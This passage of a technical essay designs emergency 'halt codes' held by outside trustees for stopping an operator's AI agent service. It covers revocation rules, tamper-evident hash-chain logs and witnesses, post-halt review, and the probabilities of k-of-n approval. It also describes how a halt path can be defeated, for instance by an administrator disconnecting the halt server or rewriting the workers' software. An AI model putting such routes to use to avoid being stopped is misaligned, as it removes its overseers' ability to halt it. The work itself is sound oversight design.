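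In February 2026, AWS began emailing approvers a one-time password whenever they voted, to stop the administrators of its identity system from resetting an approver's login and voting in that person's name (AWS, 2026). An administrator who also ran the company's email could presumably still get the password. Halt-code trustees have no accounts with the operator, so someone could instead telephone them at numbers the administrator can't change.

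Getting the trustees' consent to revoke a code could take hours at night, and a thief might use the code in the meantime. Trustees may also protect one another. If removing a trustee required all of them to agree, a dishonest trustee could block their own removal, so the threshold should be lower. The US Postal Service sets a high threshold for its inspector general, who can be removed only "for cause" and with the agreement of seven of the Service's nine governors (Congressional Research Service, 2023).

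The strongest remedy is to give the power to revoke codes to an outside registrar, such as a law firm or a specialist company. The registrar would run the halt servers and keep the trustees' telephone numbers. An administrator who wanted to revoke a code would then have to ask the registrar. To deal with stolen codes, the registrar would have to answer the telephone at night as reliably as the operator's own staff, which costs money.

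A registrar can also fail or come under pressure from the operator that pays it. One that serves many operators would attract attackers. According to Spark's glossary, attackers broke into 58 Loopring wallets in June 2024 and stole $5 million, in an attack that involved Loopring's own two-factor authentication.

The registrar also cannot prevent the administrator from disconnecting the halt server. If the worker machines need that server's continued permission to run, disconnecting it stops the service within a minute, but an administrator who can rewrite the workers' software could remove that check. The registrar therefore protects the codes more reliably than their connection to the agents.

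### A rule for five trustees

In the running example, the operator could combine these remedies so that suspending one code is quick and removing all five is slow. The registrar runs the halt servers, which enforce these rules:

1. A trustee can have their own code suspended at any time, after the registrar has called them back.
2. The administrator can immediately suspend one code. While it is suspended, suspending a second needs the agreement of two other trustees.
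3. No suspension or revocation may leave fewer than two live codes, except under rule 6.
4. A code that the administrator suspends becomes live again after seven days unless its holder or two other trustees agree to revoke it. The administrator can't suspend it again for 90 days without the same agreement.
5. Two existing trustees must approve each new trustee.
6. Removing all five codes needs the agreement of three trustees and 14 days' notice. The codes work until the notice period ends.

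All five trustees receive notice of every change.

If a burglar takes A's envelope on Saturday night and A notices on Sunday morning, A's call disables the code within minutes. No rule about revocation can prevent the burglar from using the code before then.

Suppose instead that an attacker steals the codes of A, B, C and D from a password manager. The server will suspend the first three codes but not D's, because only E's would remain. The registrar should replace A's code first and then suspend D's. Until D's code is suspended, the attacker can use it to cause one false halt. That risk is acceptable for a service where a false halt wastes a few hours, but a hospital's supplier might prefer a larger group of trustees and a higher minimum.

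The rule also works fairly well against dishonest trustees. If A demands money not to halt the service, the administrator can suspend A's code at once. If B and C are part of the plot, D and E can agree to suspend their codes too. The rule fails if four trustees are dishonest, because E alone can't supply two agreements. The operator would then have to go to court or build a new halt path, and might suffer several false halts in the meantime.

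An administrator acting alone to prevent an imminent halt can disable only one code, and the other trustees will know. If that code belongs to the most watchful trustee, the simple calculation may understate how much the chance of a missed halt rises. Removing all five codes would require persuading three trustees and then waiting two weeks, during which the codes would still work.

### Expiry

An expiry date limits how long a forgotten code can cause trouble, for instance if it was left in a desk that went to a charity shop. If each code lasts a year and losses are equally likely at any time, a code whose loss goes unnoticed keeps working for six months on average. NIST's *Authenticator Lifecycle Management*, guidance for the previous edition of its login standard, advises choosing the lifetime of a physical credential by weighing the risk of an undetected loss against the cost and trouble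 of replacement. It also advises starting renewal well before the old credential expires.

NIST advises against routine expiry for passwords because people choose weaker ones when they expect to replace them soon, but this reason doesn't apply to halt codes that a computer generates at random. The main danger is that expiry can end the arrangement without anyone revoking a code. If the operator issued all five codes on 3 March with a lifetime of one year, all five stop working on the same day. The person who organised the codes may have left the company by then, or the administrator may be glad to let them lapse. Some blockchain teams deliberately let their emergency pause contracts expire, but they announce this in advance and can vote on a replacement.

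Staggering the expiry dates is an easy improvement. With five codes that each last 365 days, one comes up for renewal every 73 days, so a neglected renewal initially leaves only one trustee without a valid code. The registrar should remind all five trustees two months before each date, so that the other four can ask why the trustee whose code is expiring hasn't received a new one. But if the administrator refuses every renewal, staggering only spreads the loss of the codes over ten months.

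The halt server should therefore keep accepting a code for 90 days after its renewal date, while sending repeated warnings, and only then mark it "expired". The last two live codes shouldn't expire until the operator has replaced them. The grace period leaves some forgotten codes live for longer. This seems acceptable, because someone who presents an overdue code is probably a trustee who forgot to renew it, since a thief would be more likely to have used it already.

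A renewal also shows whether the trustee still responds, but once a year is rather infrequent for that check. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends a test every 90 days to find team members who no longer respond. An operator could call its trustees that often without asking them to open their envelopes. If a trustee misses two calls, the operator should start looking for a replacement and keep the old code active until the new one works.

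## Recording and reviewing every use

The rules for the five trustees work only if someone can later check who asked for a suspension, when a notice period began, and whether a "used" code ever stopped anything. The table of records holds only the current state of each code, which anyone with write access can change. The halt server therefore also needs a log of dated entries that it adds to but never edits.

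### What to record

Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AU-3 Content of Audit Events*, one university's version of a common security rule, requires a record to show the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and the identity of anyone involved. In a halt log, every entry can have a number, the time in UTC, the name of the halt server, the type of event, the outcome and the code's identifier, if the server knows it. The identity field should contain "HC-0017" and not "trustee A", because the server doesn't know who typed the code. Some events need further fields:

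| Event | Additional fields |
|---|---|
| Issue | Fingerprint of the new record, people present, code it replaces |
| Confirmation | Whether the trustee's copy matched |
| Drill | Time at which each part of the test system stopped |
| Failed attempt | Network address, reason for refusal |
| Accepted halt | Network address, time the latch changed |
| Suspension or revocation | Who asked, who agreed, the reason, when it took effect |
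| Restart | Who approved it, cause of the emergency, software version |

The server writes the accepted-halt entry before the agents have stopped, so a later entry has to record when the last one stopped.

The log must not contain the code or the text of any failed attempt. MITRE's *MID-084* has a similar rule for devices with passwords, which should log each sign-in attempt and the address it came from, but not the password tried. The main risk is accidental logging. *Securing application logging*, guidance from the UK Home Office, warns developers against logging full requests or leaving debug logging on in a live system. A halt code arrives inside a request, so the operator has to turn off request logging on the web server and on anything in front of it. The operator also has to check crash-reporting software, which may attach the whole request to a report.

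Failed attempts can also overwhelm the log. If each entry takes 200 bytes, the attacker with 100,000 hijacked computers could add about 290 gigabytes a day. Recording the number of failures once a minute is enough. An attempt with a used or revoked code should get its own entry, because only someone who has seen the code could submit it.

### A chain of hashes

An ordinary log file is as easy to edit as the table. A hash chain makes many edits visible by including the previous hash in each new one. Write || for joining two pieces of text, and let h_0 be a fixed starting value. Each new entry then gets the hash

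h_i = H(h_{i-1} || entry_i)

Suppose the log has three entries:

1. 3 March, 10:00, HC-0017 issued. h_1 = H(h_0 || entry_1)
2. 3 March, 10:04, HC-0017 confirmed. h_2 = H(h_1 || entry_2)
3. 9 July, 02:41, HC-0017 accepted, service halted. h_3 = H(h_2 || entry_3)

If someone changes the time in entry 2, the entry's hash no longer equals the stored h_2. If someone deletes entry 2, entry 3 no longer matches h_3, because h_3 was calculated using h_2.

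But the chain contains no secret, so an administrator who edits entry 2 can recalculate h_2 and h_3 in a few microseconds, and the new chain is as valid as the old one. If a registrar runs the halt servers, its staff can do the same. To prevent this, somebody outside their control has to keep a copy of h_3.

| Change to the log | Chain alone | Chain and an outside copy of h_3 |
|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete entry 2, leave the hashes | Detected | Detected |
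| Delete entry 3 and h_3 | Not detected | Detected |
| Edit entry 2, recalculate h_2 and h_3 | Not detected | Detected |
| Add a false entry 4 | Not detected | Not detected |

The last row is a real limitation. A chain protects old entries from later changes, but it doesn't make a new entry true.

### Copies outside the operator's control

The halt server should send each new hash to all five trustees as soon as it adds an entry, not in a weekly email, because an administrator can still falsify an entry before its hash goes out. After that, the administrator can't delete the hash from five mailboxes at other companies. The hash is 64 characters long and doesn't need to be secret.

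A dishonest administrator could also keep two logs. Suppose the administrator revokes E's code, then gives trustees A through D the hash of a log that includes the revocation and gives E the hash of a log that doesn't. Both logs are valid, so the trustees will notice only if E compares hashes with one of the others. Crosby and Wallach (2009) describe the same danger in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. They assume the computer keeping the log can't be trusted, so they require everyone who receives a hash from it to pass the hash on immediately to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. Alternatively, the log's operator can publish the hash where every auditor will see the same one.

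An outside service called a witness can do the comparing automatically. It stores the last hash it received from a log and signs a new one only after checking that the log has grown without changing its old entries. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, set up a public directory of encryption keys that needs signatures from two of three witnesses. His own organisation runs one of the three, so at least one signature has to come from outside. The signatures add less than a second. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small witness devices held by trusted custodians, an arrangement that trustees could copy. It also points out that witnesses don't check the content of the entries. They would sign a log that recorded the improper removal of all five trustees, so a person would still have to read the log and object.

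A halt should never wait for a witness to sign, because the network may be part of the emergency. Issuing a code or restarting the service can be delayed by a second, so the server could require two witnesses' signatures before doing either.

Open Security Architecture, a website that lists NIST's security controls, includes two simpler measures: writing audit records to media that nobody can overwrite, and storing them on a physically separate system. Both are useful, but someone with access to a write-once disc can still throw it away and make another.

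### What tested logs cost and how they fail

A chain is slow to check because the auditor needs every entry. Crosby and Wallach calculated that checking one randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million could take 800 megabytes of hashes. They instead arranged the hashes in a tree, where each hash covers the two below it and the top hash covers the whole log. An auditor needs only the hashes along one path through the tree, about 3 kilobytes. Their prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core and spent 83% of its time on digital signatures. The tree took up 13.6 gigabytes, almost as much as the events themselves.

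A halt service doesn't need the tree. Crosby and Wallach consider chains feasible when events are few or every auditor receives all of them anyway, and both conditions hold here. Even with one routine entry a day, five trustees would produce perhaps 500 entries a year, few enough to fit in an email attachment.

Certificate Transparency is the best-known large system of this kind. Since 2013, certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, have submitted the certificates they issue to public logs. Web browsers generally reject a certificate that lacks proof that a log accepted it, according to Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025). Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

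*End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, was paying close to seven figures a year in cloud costs for its older logs, which held 7 to 10 terabytes in each section. A newer design stores the log as plain files, and Valsorda estimated that his own log of this kind would cost about $10,000 a year. Almost all of this expense comes from the number of certificates. With far fewer entries, a halt log would cost very little to store, and the operator would mainly pay for people to read the entries.

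These logs break fairly often. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. He traces only one to a security compromise. At least six happened because a log issued receipts for certificates before adding them, and in some cases it lost the certificates. Ayer recommends storing the new state of the log before issuing a receipt. The halt server already writes the log entry and the latch together, so after that write it can display "Halt accepted" with the new hash, and A can photograph the screen as a receipt.

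In 2020 two logs failed after their operator connected a test log to the live system's storage, so two programs were writing to the same place. Several halt servers sharing one chain could have a similar problem if they lost contact with each other and each added a different entry at the same position. It is safer for each server to keep its own chain and regularly record the others' latest hashes in it.

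A mismatch doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, reports that his monitoring software found that the published hash of a log called Yeti 2022 didn't match its first 65,569,149 certificates. He traced this to a single flipped bit in the hash of one certificate, probably caused by a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. The log had to close because its operator couldn't repair it without finding a certificate that produced the wrong hash. Web users noticed nothing, since browsers require receipts from several logs.

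A halt-code operator should keep full copies of the log in several places, so that investigators can compare them and find the damaged entry. If the log is beyond repair, the operator can start a new one whose first entry contains the old log's last hash and an explanation. Ayer's figures suggest that most mismatches probably come from faults rather than tampering, though the companies he studied had less reason to cheat than an administrator trying to hide a revocation.

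### Finding deleted and substituted records

With a trustworthy log, the operator doesn't need to wait for the yearly test to discover that someone has tampered with the table of hashes. When the server issues A's code, it also generates a random value r and logs the fingerprint

f_A = H(r || HC-0017 || h_A)

It keeps the random value r beside A's record. Without r, someone who has only the log can't test guesses at A's code, which matters if A chose a weak one.

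Once an hour, a program that the administrator can't alter reads the log from the beginning and works out which codes should exist and what state each should be in. It then compares the result with the table. If HC-0017 is missing from the table but the log has no revocation, someone deleted it. If the fingerprint doesn't match, someone with write access replaced the hash. If the status is "used" but the log has no accepted halt, someone changed the status by hand. The same program can check a table restored from a backup.

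A careful intruder would add a false log entry as well, recording a replacement code for A that A never received. The table and the log would then agree, and only A would know that no meeting had taken place. A should therefore get a notice of every entry about A's code. Valsorda's directory relies on the same check. Its operator could give out a false key for a user, but the false key would stay in the log, where the user could find it.

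The operator could still hide a recent entry by showing the trustees yesterday's log. Valsorda's first version didn't check for this, so he made the software look at the time on the witnesses' signatures. A halt server should add an entry every day, even if nothing has happened, so that a trustee who hears nothing for two days knows to ask why. These measures don't show that the halt page uses the table that the program checks, which is another reason to hold drills.

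### Who presented the code

After the halt on 9 July, the log shows that someone presented HC-0017 at 02:41, but not that it was A. A burglar may have found the envelope, A's husband may have typed the code on A's instructions, or an employee may have found a copy in an old crash report. The network address is weak evidence, because A might use a borrowed phone and a thief might use A's wireless network. A signature from a hardware token would be stronger evidence, but it would still show only that someone had the token and could unlock it.

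The quickest way to learn more is for the registrar to phone A and log the answer. A can lie, but if A promptly denies using the code, the search for a leak can start while the evidence is fresh.

An operator could instead give all five trustees the same code, as several people once shared Bitcoin's alert key. This doesn't reduce the risk of theft. If each copy has an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is

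1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

whether the copies are identical or different. With a shared code, though, nobody can tell whose copy leaked, and a single halt or revocation disables all five copies.

A shared code has the advantage of partly hiding who acted. A trustee who also consults for the operator might hesitate to halt the service under their own name, and a few minutes of hesitation could do more damage than a false halt. Legal protection may help, but it depends on the country and the trustee's position. Anonymity among five people is also limited, because the operator can ask each of them or stop hiring any of them.

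Separate codes with hidden names are a better compromise. The registrar keeps the list that connects HC-0017 to A, and the operator sees only the number. The registrar also has to arrange A's replacement code, or the operator could identify A by noticing who comes in for a meeting. The people reviewing the halt can learn the name if they need it. Hiding the name protects A from an angry manager, but not from a court order or a careless registrar.

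### Review after a halt

The operator should preserve the evidence before restarting anything. This includes the suspended agents' memory, instructions and outputs, the gateway's traffic records, the alarms that staff received and every copy of the halt log. CSF Tools' *03.03*, a page of NIST audit requirements, calls for keeping the original content and time order of audit records for later investigation, so investigators should work on copies. The operator should also keep messages and call records between A and the administrator, which may show whether anyone tried the normal route.

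The halt page shouldn't ask A for a reason before it stops the service. Afterwards, the review might follow this timetable:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Within 15 minutes | The registrar asks A whether A used the code and what A saw |
| Before the restart | Staff copy the evidence, with a trustee or the registrar watching |
| Within 3 days | A gives a written account |
| Within 30 days | The reviewers publish their findings to the operator and all the trustees |

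In the written account, A should explain what A knew at the time and how A knew it, whom A tried to reach, and why waiting seemed worse than halting. A should also say where the code was and who else could have read it. A doesn't have to diagnose the fault. The decision to restart shouldn't wait for a verdict on A, since customers may need the service weeks before the reviewers finish.

Neither A nor the administrator should judge the halt. A panel of three could judge it, with a manager from another part of the operator, a trustee other than A, and an outsider chosen by the registrar. The trustee on the panel may be inclined to protect A and the manager to protect the company, so the outsider will often have the deciding vote.

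The panel should judge A's decision by what A could reasonably have known, not by whether the emergency was real. If a missed halt is again 20 times as bad as a false one and no other trustee can act in time, A should halt the service whenever the chance of a real emergency exceeds about 5%. Halts made right at that threshold would be false 20 times out of 21, even though each was the best choice. For a service with four other live codes, where the threshold is one-third, two out of three borderline halts would still be false.

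If a trustee halts the system by mistake but in good faith, the operator should bear the cost, give the trustee a new code and fix whatever misled them. Punishing the trustee would make the others slower to act. It would also give the trustee a reason to claim falsely that someone had stolen the code, which would waste the investigators' time. If a trustee makes the same honest mistake three times in a year, the others can reasonably agree to replace them. A trustee who halts the service out of spite should lose the role, even if the AI agents happened to be attacking someone at the time.

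The panel should also meet after a serious incident in which nobody used a code. The log won't show that a trustee saw the trouble and decided to wait, so the registrar has to ask all five trustees what they knew and when. Failed attempts are worth checking too, because one may have come from a trustee whose code no longer worked.

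## Administrator control, single-trustee halts and joint approval compared

Trustees need meetings, envelopes, yearly tests and a panel to judge their actions. An operator could avoid all of this by leaving the decision to halt with its own administrators, as most companies do. Alternatively, it could keep the trustees and reduce the risk of a mistaken halt by requiring several of them to agree.

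### The case for administrator control

An administrator can log in with a passkey, a secret key on a phone or hardware token that signs a request from the real website and won't work on a fake one. A paper halt code has no such protection. The login also links each order to a named account, whereas the operator may need days to find out who entered trustee A's code. If an administrator resigns or loses a phone, the operator can disable the account without consulting trustees or waiting out a notice period.

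An administrator's most important advantage is technical knowledge. An administrator knows what the service looks like on an ordinary night, while a trustee might mistake routine maintenance for an attack. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, makes a similar point about auditors. They need to know what an action does and ideally why someone took it, so they are usually that person's teammates or managers. An administrator can also stop one faulty agent and leave the other 199 running, which a halt code can't do.

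Administrators also use their accounts every day, so somebody notices quickly when the login breaks, whereas emergency credentials can fail unnoticed. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that an organisation that doesn't test them may discover in a crisis that they have expired or that the alerts don't work.

A well-run company can limit the damage a careless or dishonest administrator can do. Barrett and colleagues describe access that ends after a set time, requests tied to a ticket number that software can check, and approval by a second employee. For most faults, having an administrator stop the agent under these controls is better than telephoning a lawyer who holds a halt code, and the trustees are there for the remaining cases.

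### How administrator control fails

Microsoft's guidance for Entra, its login service for organisations, lists several ways an organisation can lose all administrator access. The organisation's own login server may go down, a mobile network failure may block the text messages or calls administrators need to log in, or the last person with full access may leave.

Some companies give administrators no permanent powers and make them request activation of their role each time. If nobody has chosen who approves these requests, the active administrators do it by default. When no administrator is active, nobody can approve the first request, and the whole company is locked out without any technical fault.

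A stolen account is worse than an outage, because the intruder can use the administrator's powers while the administrator can't. An intruder who wants the agents to keep running could change the administrator's password and remove colleagues' access. Barrett and colleagues advise companies to assume that some employees will fall for phishing emails and to plan for the consequences.

An administrator may also have reasons not to halt a service that is hurting someone else. If a missed halt is 20 times as bad as a false one and nobody else can act, halting is the better choice once the chance of a real emergency exceeds about 5%. But suppose the administrator expects a furious manager after a false halt and little blame for damage at other companies. If this makes a false halt feel five times as costly, the administrator will wait until the chance reaches

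5 / (5 + 20) = 20%

Nobody in this example is dishonest, but the administrator weighs different consequences than the public would. A trustee who depends on the operator's fees could have the same problem. Barrett and colleagues note that an outside auditor may want to be hired again by the company.

### Break-glass accounts

Many companies already have a middle course, the break-glass account for emergencies, named after fire alarms behind glass. Microsoft recommends at least two such accounts, with the following precautions:

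- The account uses a different login method from the everyday accounts and doesn't depend on the company's own login server.
- The company exempts it from access rules that could block it in an emergency.
- Its credentials don't expire through disuse, and the company keeps them in fireproof safes in separate places.
- Every login triggers an alert, and a review then decides whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse.
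- Staff test the account at least every 90 days and after relevant staff changes.

Microsoft also advises that any device used to log in should have two network connections that won't fail for the same reason. Trustees would benefit from the same arrangement, such as home broadband and a phone on another company's network.

Google's break-glass mechanism for network access works only from "panic rooms", which have extra physical security. Barrett and colleagues say that only the engineers responsible for keeping the service running should normally have break-glass access. They warn that people can start using it for everyday work, so a team might review each week's uses together and ask why the normal tools weren't enough.

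These accounts deal well with lockouts. Microsoft's don't rely on a company's own login server, but they are still accounts in Entra, so an Entra outage would presumably disable them. Emergency accounts also don't help when the company doesn't want to stop its AI system, because the company's employees hold the keys to the safes.

The operator can't solve this by giving the account to an outsider, because Microsoft's emergency accounts have the highest administrative role. A trustee with one could read customers' data, delete the service or remove everyone else's access. Barrett and colleagues point out that such broad access is hard to audit. A log may record that someone opened a session but not what they did in it, and a knowledgeable insider can often avoid leaving a useful record.

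They propose replacing broad access with narrow tools that each do one job. One of their examples, which could easily be adapted for a halt, is OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to servers remotely. It can tie a key to a single command, so that whoever connects with that key can run nothing else. Trustee A could hold a key tied to the command "halt" on the halt server, and the key would work without the operator's central login. A would need a computer and some technical confidence, but the key would be a stronger credential than a typed code and would give A no more power over the service.

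### The chance of each error

Once several people can halt the service, the operator has to decide how many of them must agree. Suppose there are n holders and the service stops when any k of them act. In an ambiguous episode, something looks wrong but there is no emergency, and each holder wrongly tries to halt with probability p. In a real emergency, each holder fails to act with probability q, perhaps because they are asleep, can't find the code or misjudge the danger. (This q has nothing to do with the one in the revocation formula.) If the holders' errors are independent, the chances of a false halt and a missed halt are

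P_false = Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j), for j from k to n

P_missed = Σ C(n, j) · (1 − q)^j · q^(n − j), for j from 0 to k − 1

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. The first sum covers every case in which at least k people make the mistake, and the second covers every case in which fewer than k act.

This comparison assumes p = 1% and q = 40%. Both values are illustrative, since nobody has measured either rate for trustees. The 40% is higher than the 27% of Tuta users who couldn't promise to reach their recovery code within ten minutes, because a trustee also has to notice the emergency and decide to act.

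Under a 2-of-5 rule, the halt fails if no trustee acts (probability 0.4^5 = 1.0%) or if exactly one does (5 × 0.6 × 0.4^4 = 7.7%), for a total of 8.7%. The last column below compares the rules over 100 ambiguous episodes and five emergencies, counting each false halt as 1 and each missed halt as 20.

| Who can halt | False halts per ambiguous episode | Missed halts per emergency | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
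| One administrator | 1% | 40% | 41 |
| Any 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 1.0% | 5.9 |
| Any 2 of 5 | 0.1% | 8.7% | 8.8 |
| Any 3 of 5 | about 0.001% | 31.7% | 31.7 |

An administrator who is on call and knows the system probably misses fewer than the 40% of emergencies the table assumes. A single administrator who missed 10% would do almost as well as the 2-of-5 rule. Five administrators who could each stop the service would do as well as five trustees, because the formula depends only on how many people there are and how often they err. Trustees are worth the extra trouble only if they fail for different reasons than the administrators do, for example because they don't share the administrators' login system or manager.

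In practice the operator would keep its administrator and add the trustees, so any one of six people could halt the service. With the same inputs, they would miss 0.4% of emergencies and wrongly halt the service in 5.9% of ambiguous episodes.

### When one code should be enough

Let E be what emergencies would cost in a year if nobody ever halted the service, and A what ambiguous episodes would cost if every one of them led to a halt. A rule's expected cost is then

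P_false · A + P_missed · E

Changing from 1-of-5 to 2-of-5 raises the chance of a missed halt by 0.0768 and lowers the chance of a false one by 0.0480. The 1-of-5 rule is therefore cheaper when

0.0768 · E > 0.0480 · A

which means that E has to be more than about 0.63 times A. If a missed halt is 20 times as bad as a false one, a single code should be enough as long as there is at least one real emergency for every 32 ambiguous episodes. I would expect many operators of agents with access to other companies' systems to be above that line, but an operator can check its own incident records.

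The answer depends heavily on how reliable the trustees are. In general, the threshold for E/A is

p(1 − p)^4 / ((1 − q) · q^4)

If each trustee fails in only 20% of emergencies, the threshold rises from 0.63 to 7.5, and requiring two codes is often better. If each fails in 60%, the threshold falls to 0.19. Requiring a second code is therefore practical only for an operator whose trustees can be relied on to respond promptly.

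Requiring three of the five is hard to justify with these inputs. It beats 2-of-5 only when A is more than about 237 times E, as might be true of a service that a hospital depends on and that can do little harm by itself. When E is more than about 93 times A, halting automatically at every alarm is better than waiting for anybody to decide.

### Committees and polyarchies

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how an organisation's structure combines its members' mistakes. They compared hierarchies, where a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, with what they called polyarchies, where approval from any one member is enough. Five trustees who can each halt an AI system alone are a polyarchy, with the halt as the project.

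Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees in which k of n members must agree. The error formulas above are theirs, applied to halts instead of business projects. They also proved that the best k is below a simple majority if good projects matter more in total than bad ones and members reject good projects more often than they approve bad ones. Trustees who miss 40% of emergencies and wrongly halt 1% of the time easily meet the second condition. If E is also greater than A, the best k for five trustees is one or two.

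They also found that the best k rises with the size of the committee, but more slowly. With ten trustees and the same inputs, a 2-of-10 rule gives 0.4% false halts and 0.2% missed ones, both lower than under 1-of-5. Keeping k at one would be a mistake for most operators with ten trustees, since 1-of-10 beats 2-of-10 only when E is more than 58 times A.

Sah and Stiglitz point out that if evaluating projects cost nothing, an organisation could make perfect decisions just by adding members. But ten trustees need twice as many meetings and phone calls as five, and they hold twice as many envelopes that a thief could steal. The formula also leaves out time. Lido's signers took almost 25 minutes to get together in a drill, and the agents keep running while a server waits for the second code.

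### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied what happens when any member of a well-meaning group can act alone. Each person estimates whether an action would do good and takes it if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic person therefore decides for everyone. If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly thinking that a harmful action is good, the chance that somebody takes it is

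1 − (1 − p)^N

This is the false-halt formula for k = 1, and it gives the 4.9% in the table. The curse can be much stronger. In one of their examples, the action is harmful by an amount equal to the typical error in people's estimates. One person acting alone would take it about 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one of four people would take it is about 50%.

The same effect occurs in reverse when any member can block an action. If all five trustees had to agree to a halt, each would have a veto, and with the inputs above they would miss 92% of emergencies.

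Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. The group can share what it knows before anyone acts, it can vote, or each member can demand stronger evidence before acting, in case they are the most optimistic member. The third needs no communication, which makes it tempting at night, when other members are hard to reach. In their worked example, the extra caution grows quickly with group size, and a member of a group of four should require about twice as much apparent benefit as a member of a group of two.

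But trustees could easily take this too far. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance of an emergency and notices that none of the other four has halted the service. In a real emergency, all four would stay silent with probability 0.4^4 = 2.6%. In an ambiguous episode, they would do so with probability 0.99^4 = 96%. If all four have seen the same evidence and had time to act, A should lower the estimate to

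0.026 / (0.026 + 0.96) ≈ 2.6%

which is below the 5% at which A ought to halt. If A is simply the first to notice, however, the silence means nothing, and A should still halt. And if all five trustees treat one another's silence as evidence, they can all wait while the agents do more damage. It would be better for A to telephone B than to guess what B thinks.

Bostrom and colleagues also consider a historical objection to their advice, which is that many valuable reforms and discoveries came from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures,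 and that the curse could still be real even if other pressures used to hold people back too much.

A trustee who halts a service against the wishes of everyone at the company is in some ways like a whistleblower. The case for letting one person act is stronger for a halt than for an irreversible leak, because the operator can restart the service. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the unilateralist's curse is milder for reversible actions, although it still wastes resources.

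### When the holders fail together

The figures for several trustees look so good because the formula treats their errors as independent, but real trustees read the same news, may live in the same city and depend on the same halt page.

Suppose that in 10% of emergencies something stops all five trustees at once, such as a broken halt page or an attack that nobody outside the company can see. In the other 90%, each fails independently with probability one third, so each trustee's overall failure rate is still 40%. The chance of a missed halt under the 1-of-5 rule then rises from 1.0% to 10.4%. Under 2-of-5 it rises from 8.7% to 14.1%. Adding trustees cannot bring either figure below 10%, so the operator would do better to build a second halt page or share its alarms with the trustees.

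False halts can also have a common cause. An attacker might send all five trustees a convincing fake news story about the agents. If this happens in 0.5% of ambiguous episodes and fools all five, while each trustee's overall error rate stays at 1%, the 2-of-5 rule produces a false halt in about 0.5% of episodes instead of 0.1%. Requiring a third code barely helps, because the same story fools the third trustee too.

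These common causes hardly change the choice between requiring one code and requiring two. When both are present, the 1-of-5 rule is better if E exceeds 0.66 times A, compared with 0.63 before. But the choice matters less because the two rules now perform more alike.

Pressure from colleagues can also produce shared errors. Barrett and colleagues describe an engineer who doesn't feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over their desk. They recommend letting approvers refer a decision to a security team afterwards and having someone independent audit some approvals. They consider joint approval of little value if nobody can comfortably refuse. Pressure on trustees could either prompt a halt or delay one. Under a 2-of-5 rule, B might enter a code out of loyalty to A, or the operator's chief executive might telephone all five and ask them to wait another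 hour. A trustee who can halt the system alone at least doesn't need to persuade anybody.

Requiring several codes also protects against theft only if a thief has to steal them separately. If each code has an independent 2% risk of theft per year, as assumed earlier, thieves have a 9.6% chance of getting at least one of the five codes and a 0.4% chance of getting at least two. But if three trustees use the same password manager, one break-in can defeat even a 3-of-5 rule. Google found the same weakness in joint approval by employees. Barrett and colleagues explain that the approvers all use the same kind of centrally managed workstation, so an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over several. Google therefore requires approval on a separate, better-protected phone for very risky operations. Trustees with different employers, devices and storage methods would already have some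 of this protection.

### Coercion

Someone might threaten a trustee to stop the service or to keep it running. An attacker has to control k of the n trustees to force a halt and n − k + 1 to prevent one, so raising k makes it harder to force a halt but easier to prevent one.

| Who can halt | People to coerce to force a halt | People to coerce to prevent one |
|---|---|---|
| One administrator | 1 | 1 |
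| Any 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Any 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Any 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |

An operator worried about extortion should therefore raise k, and a regulator worried that the operator will pressure the trustees should lower it. The table counts only the people who can halt the system, so it leaves out an administrator who can disconnect the halt server and is a much easier target than five trustees.

An operator could use money as well as threats to prevent a halt, for example by offering a trustee a large consulting contract, and nothing in the log would show it. An outside registrar could pay the trustees a fixed fee and ask them each year about other income from the operator.

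No trustee should risk injury to protect a code. For an ordinary agent service, the best instruction is to give an attacker what they want and call the registrar once it is safe, because a false halt stops the service for only a few hours. The operator could also issue a duress code, which stops the service like the real one but also sends the registrar a silent request to call the police. A duress code should not only appear to stop the service, because the attacker might check and a frightened trustee might use it by mistake in a real emergency.

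Coercion to prevent a halt is harder to deal with because nothing visible happens. If someone threatens a trustee's family, the other trustees won't know that the trustee can't act. This is a good reason not to publish all five names, although some public trustees, such as a regulator, can't be anonymous.

### The escalator at Davis station

The escalator accident that Perez recounts, at Davis station near Boston in February 2026, is an extreme case of a 1-of-n rule, since nobody needed permission to press the stop button. According to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), more than a dozen people passed the trapped man in 22 minutes and none pressed the button, though two briefly tried to help him. The station's inspector had been on duty since 4:45 and was working through the opening tasks. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident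 Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that a passer-by called the emergency number after about 18 minutes, and that the man died in hospital ten days later.

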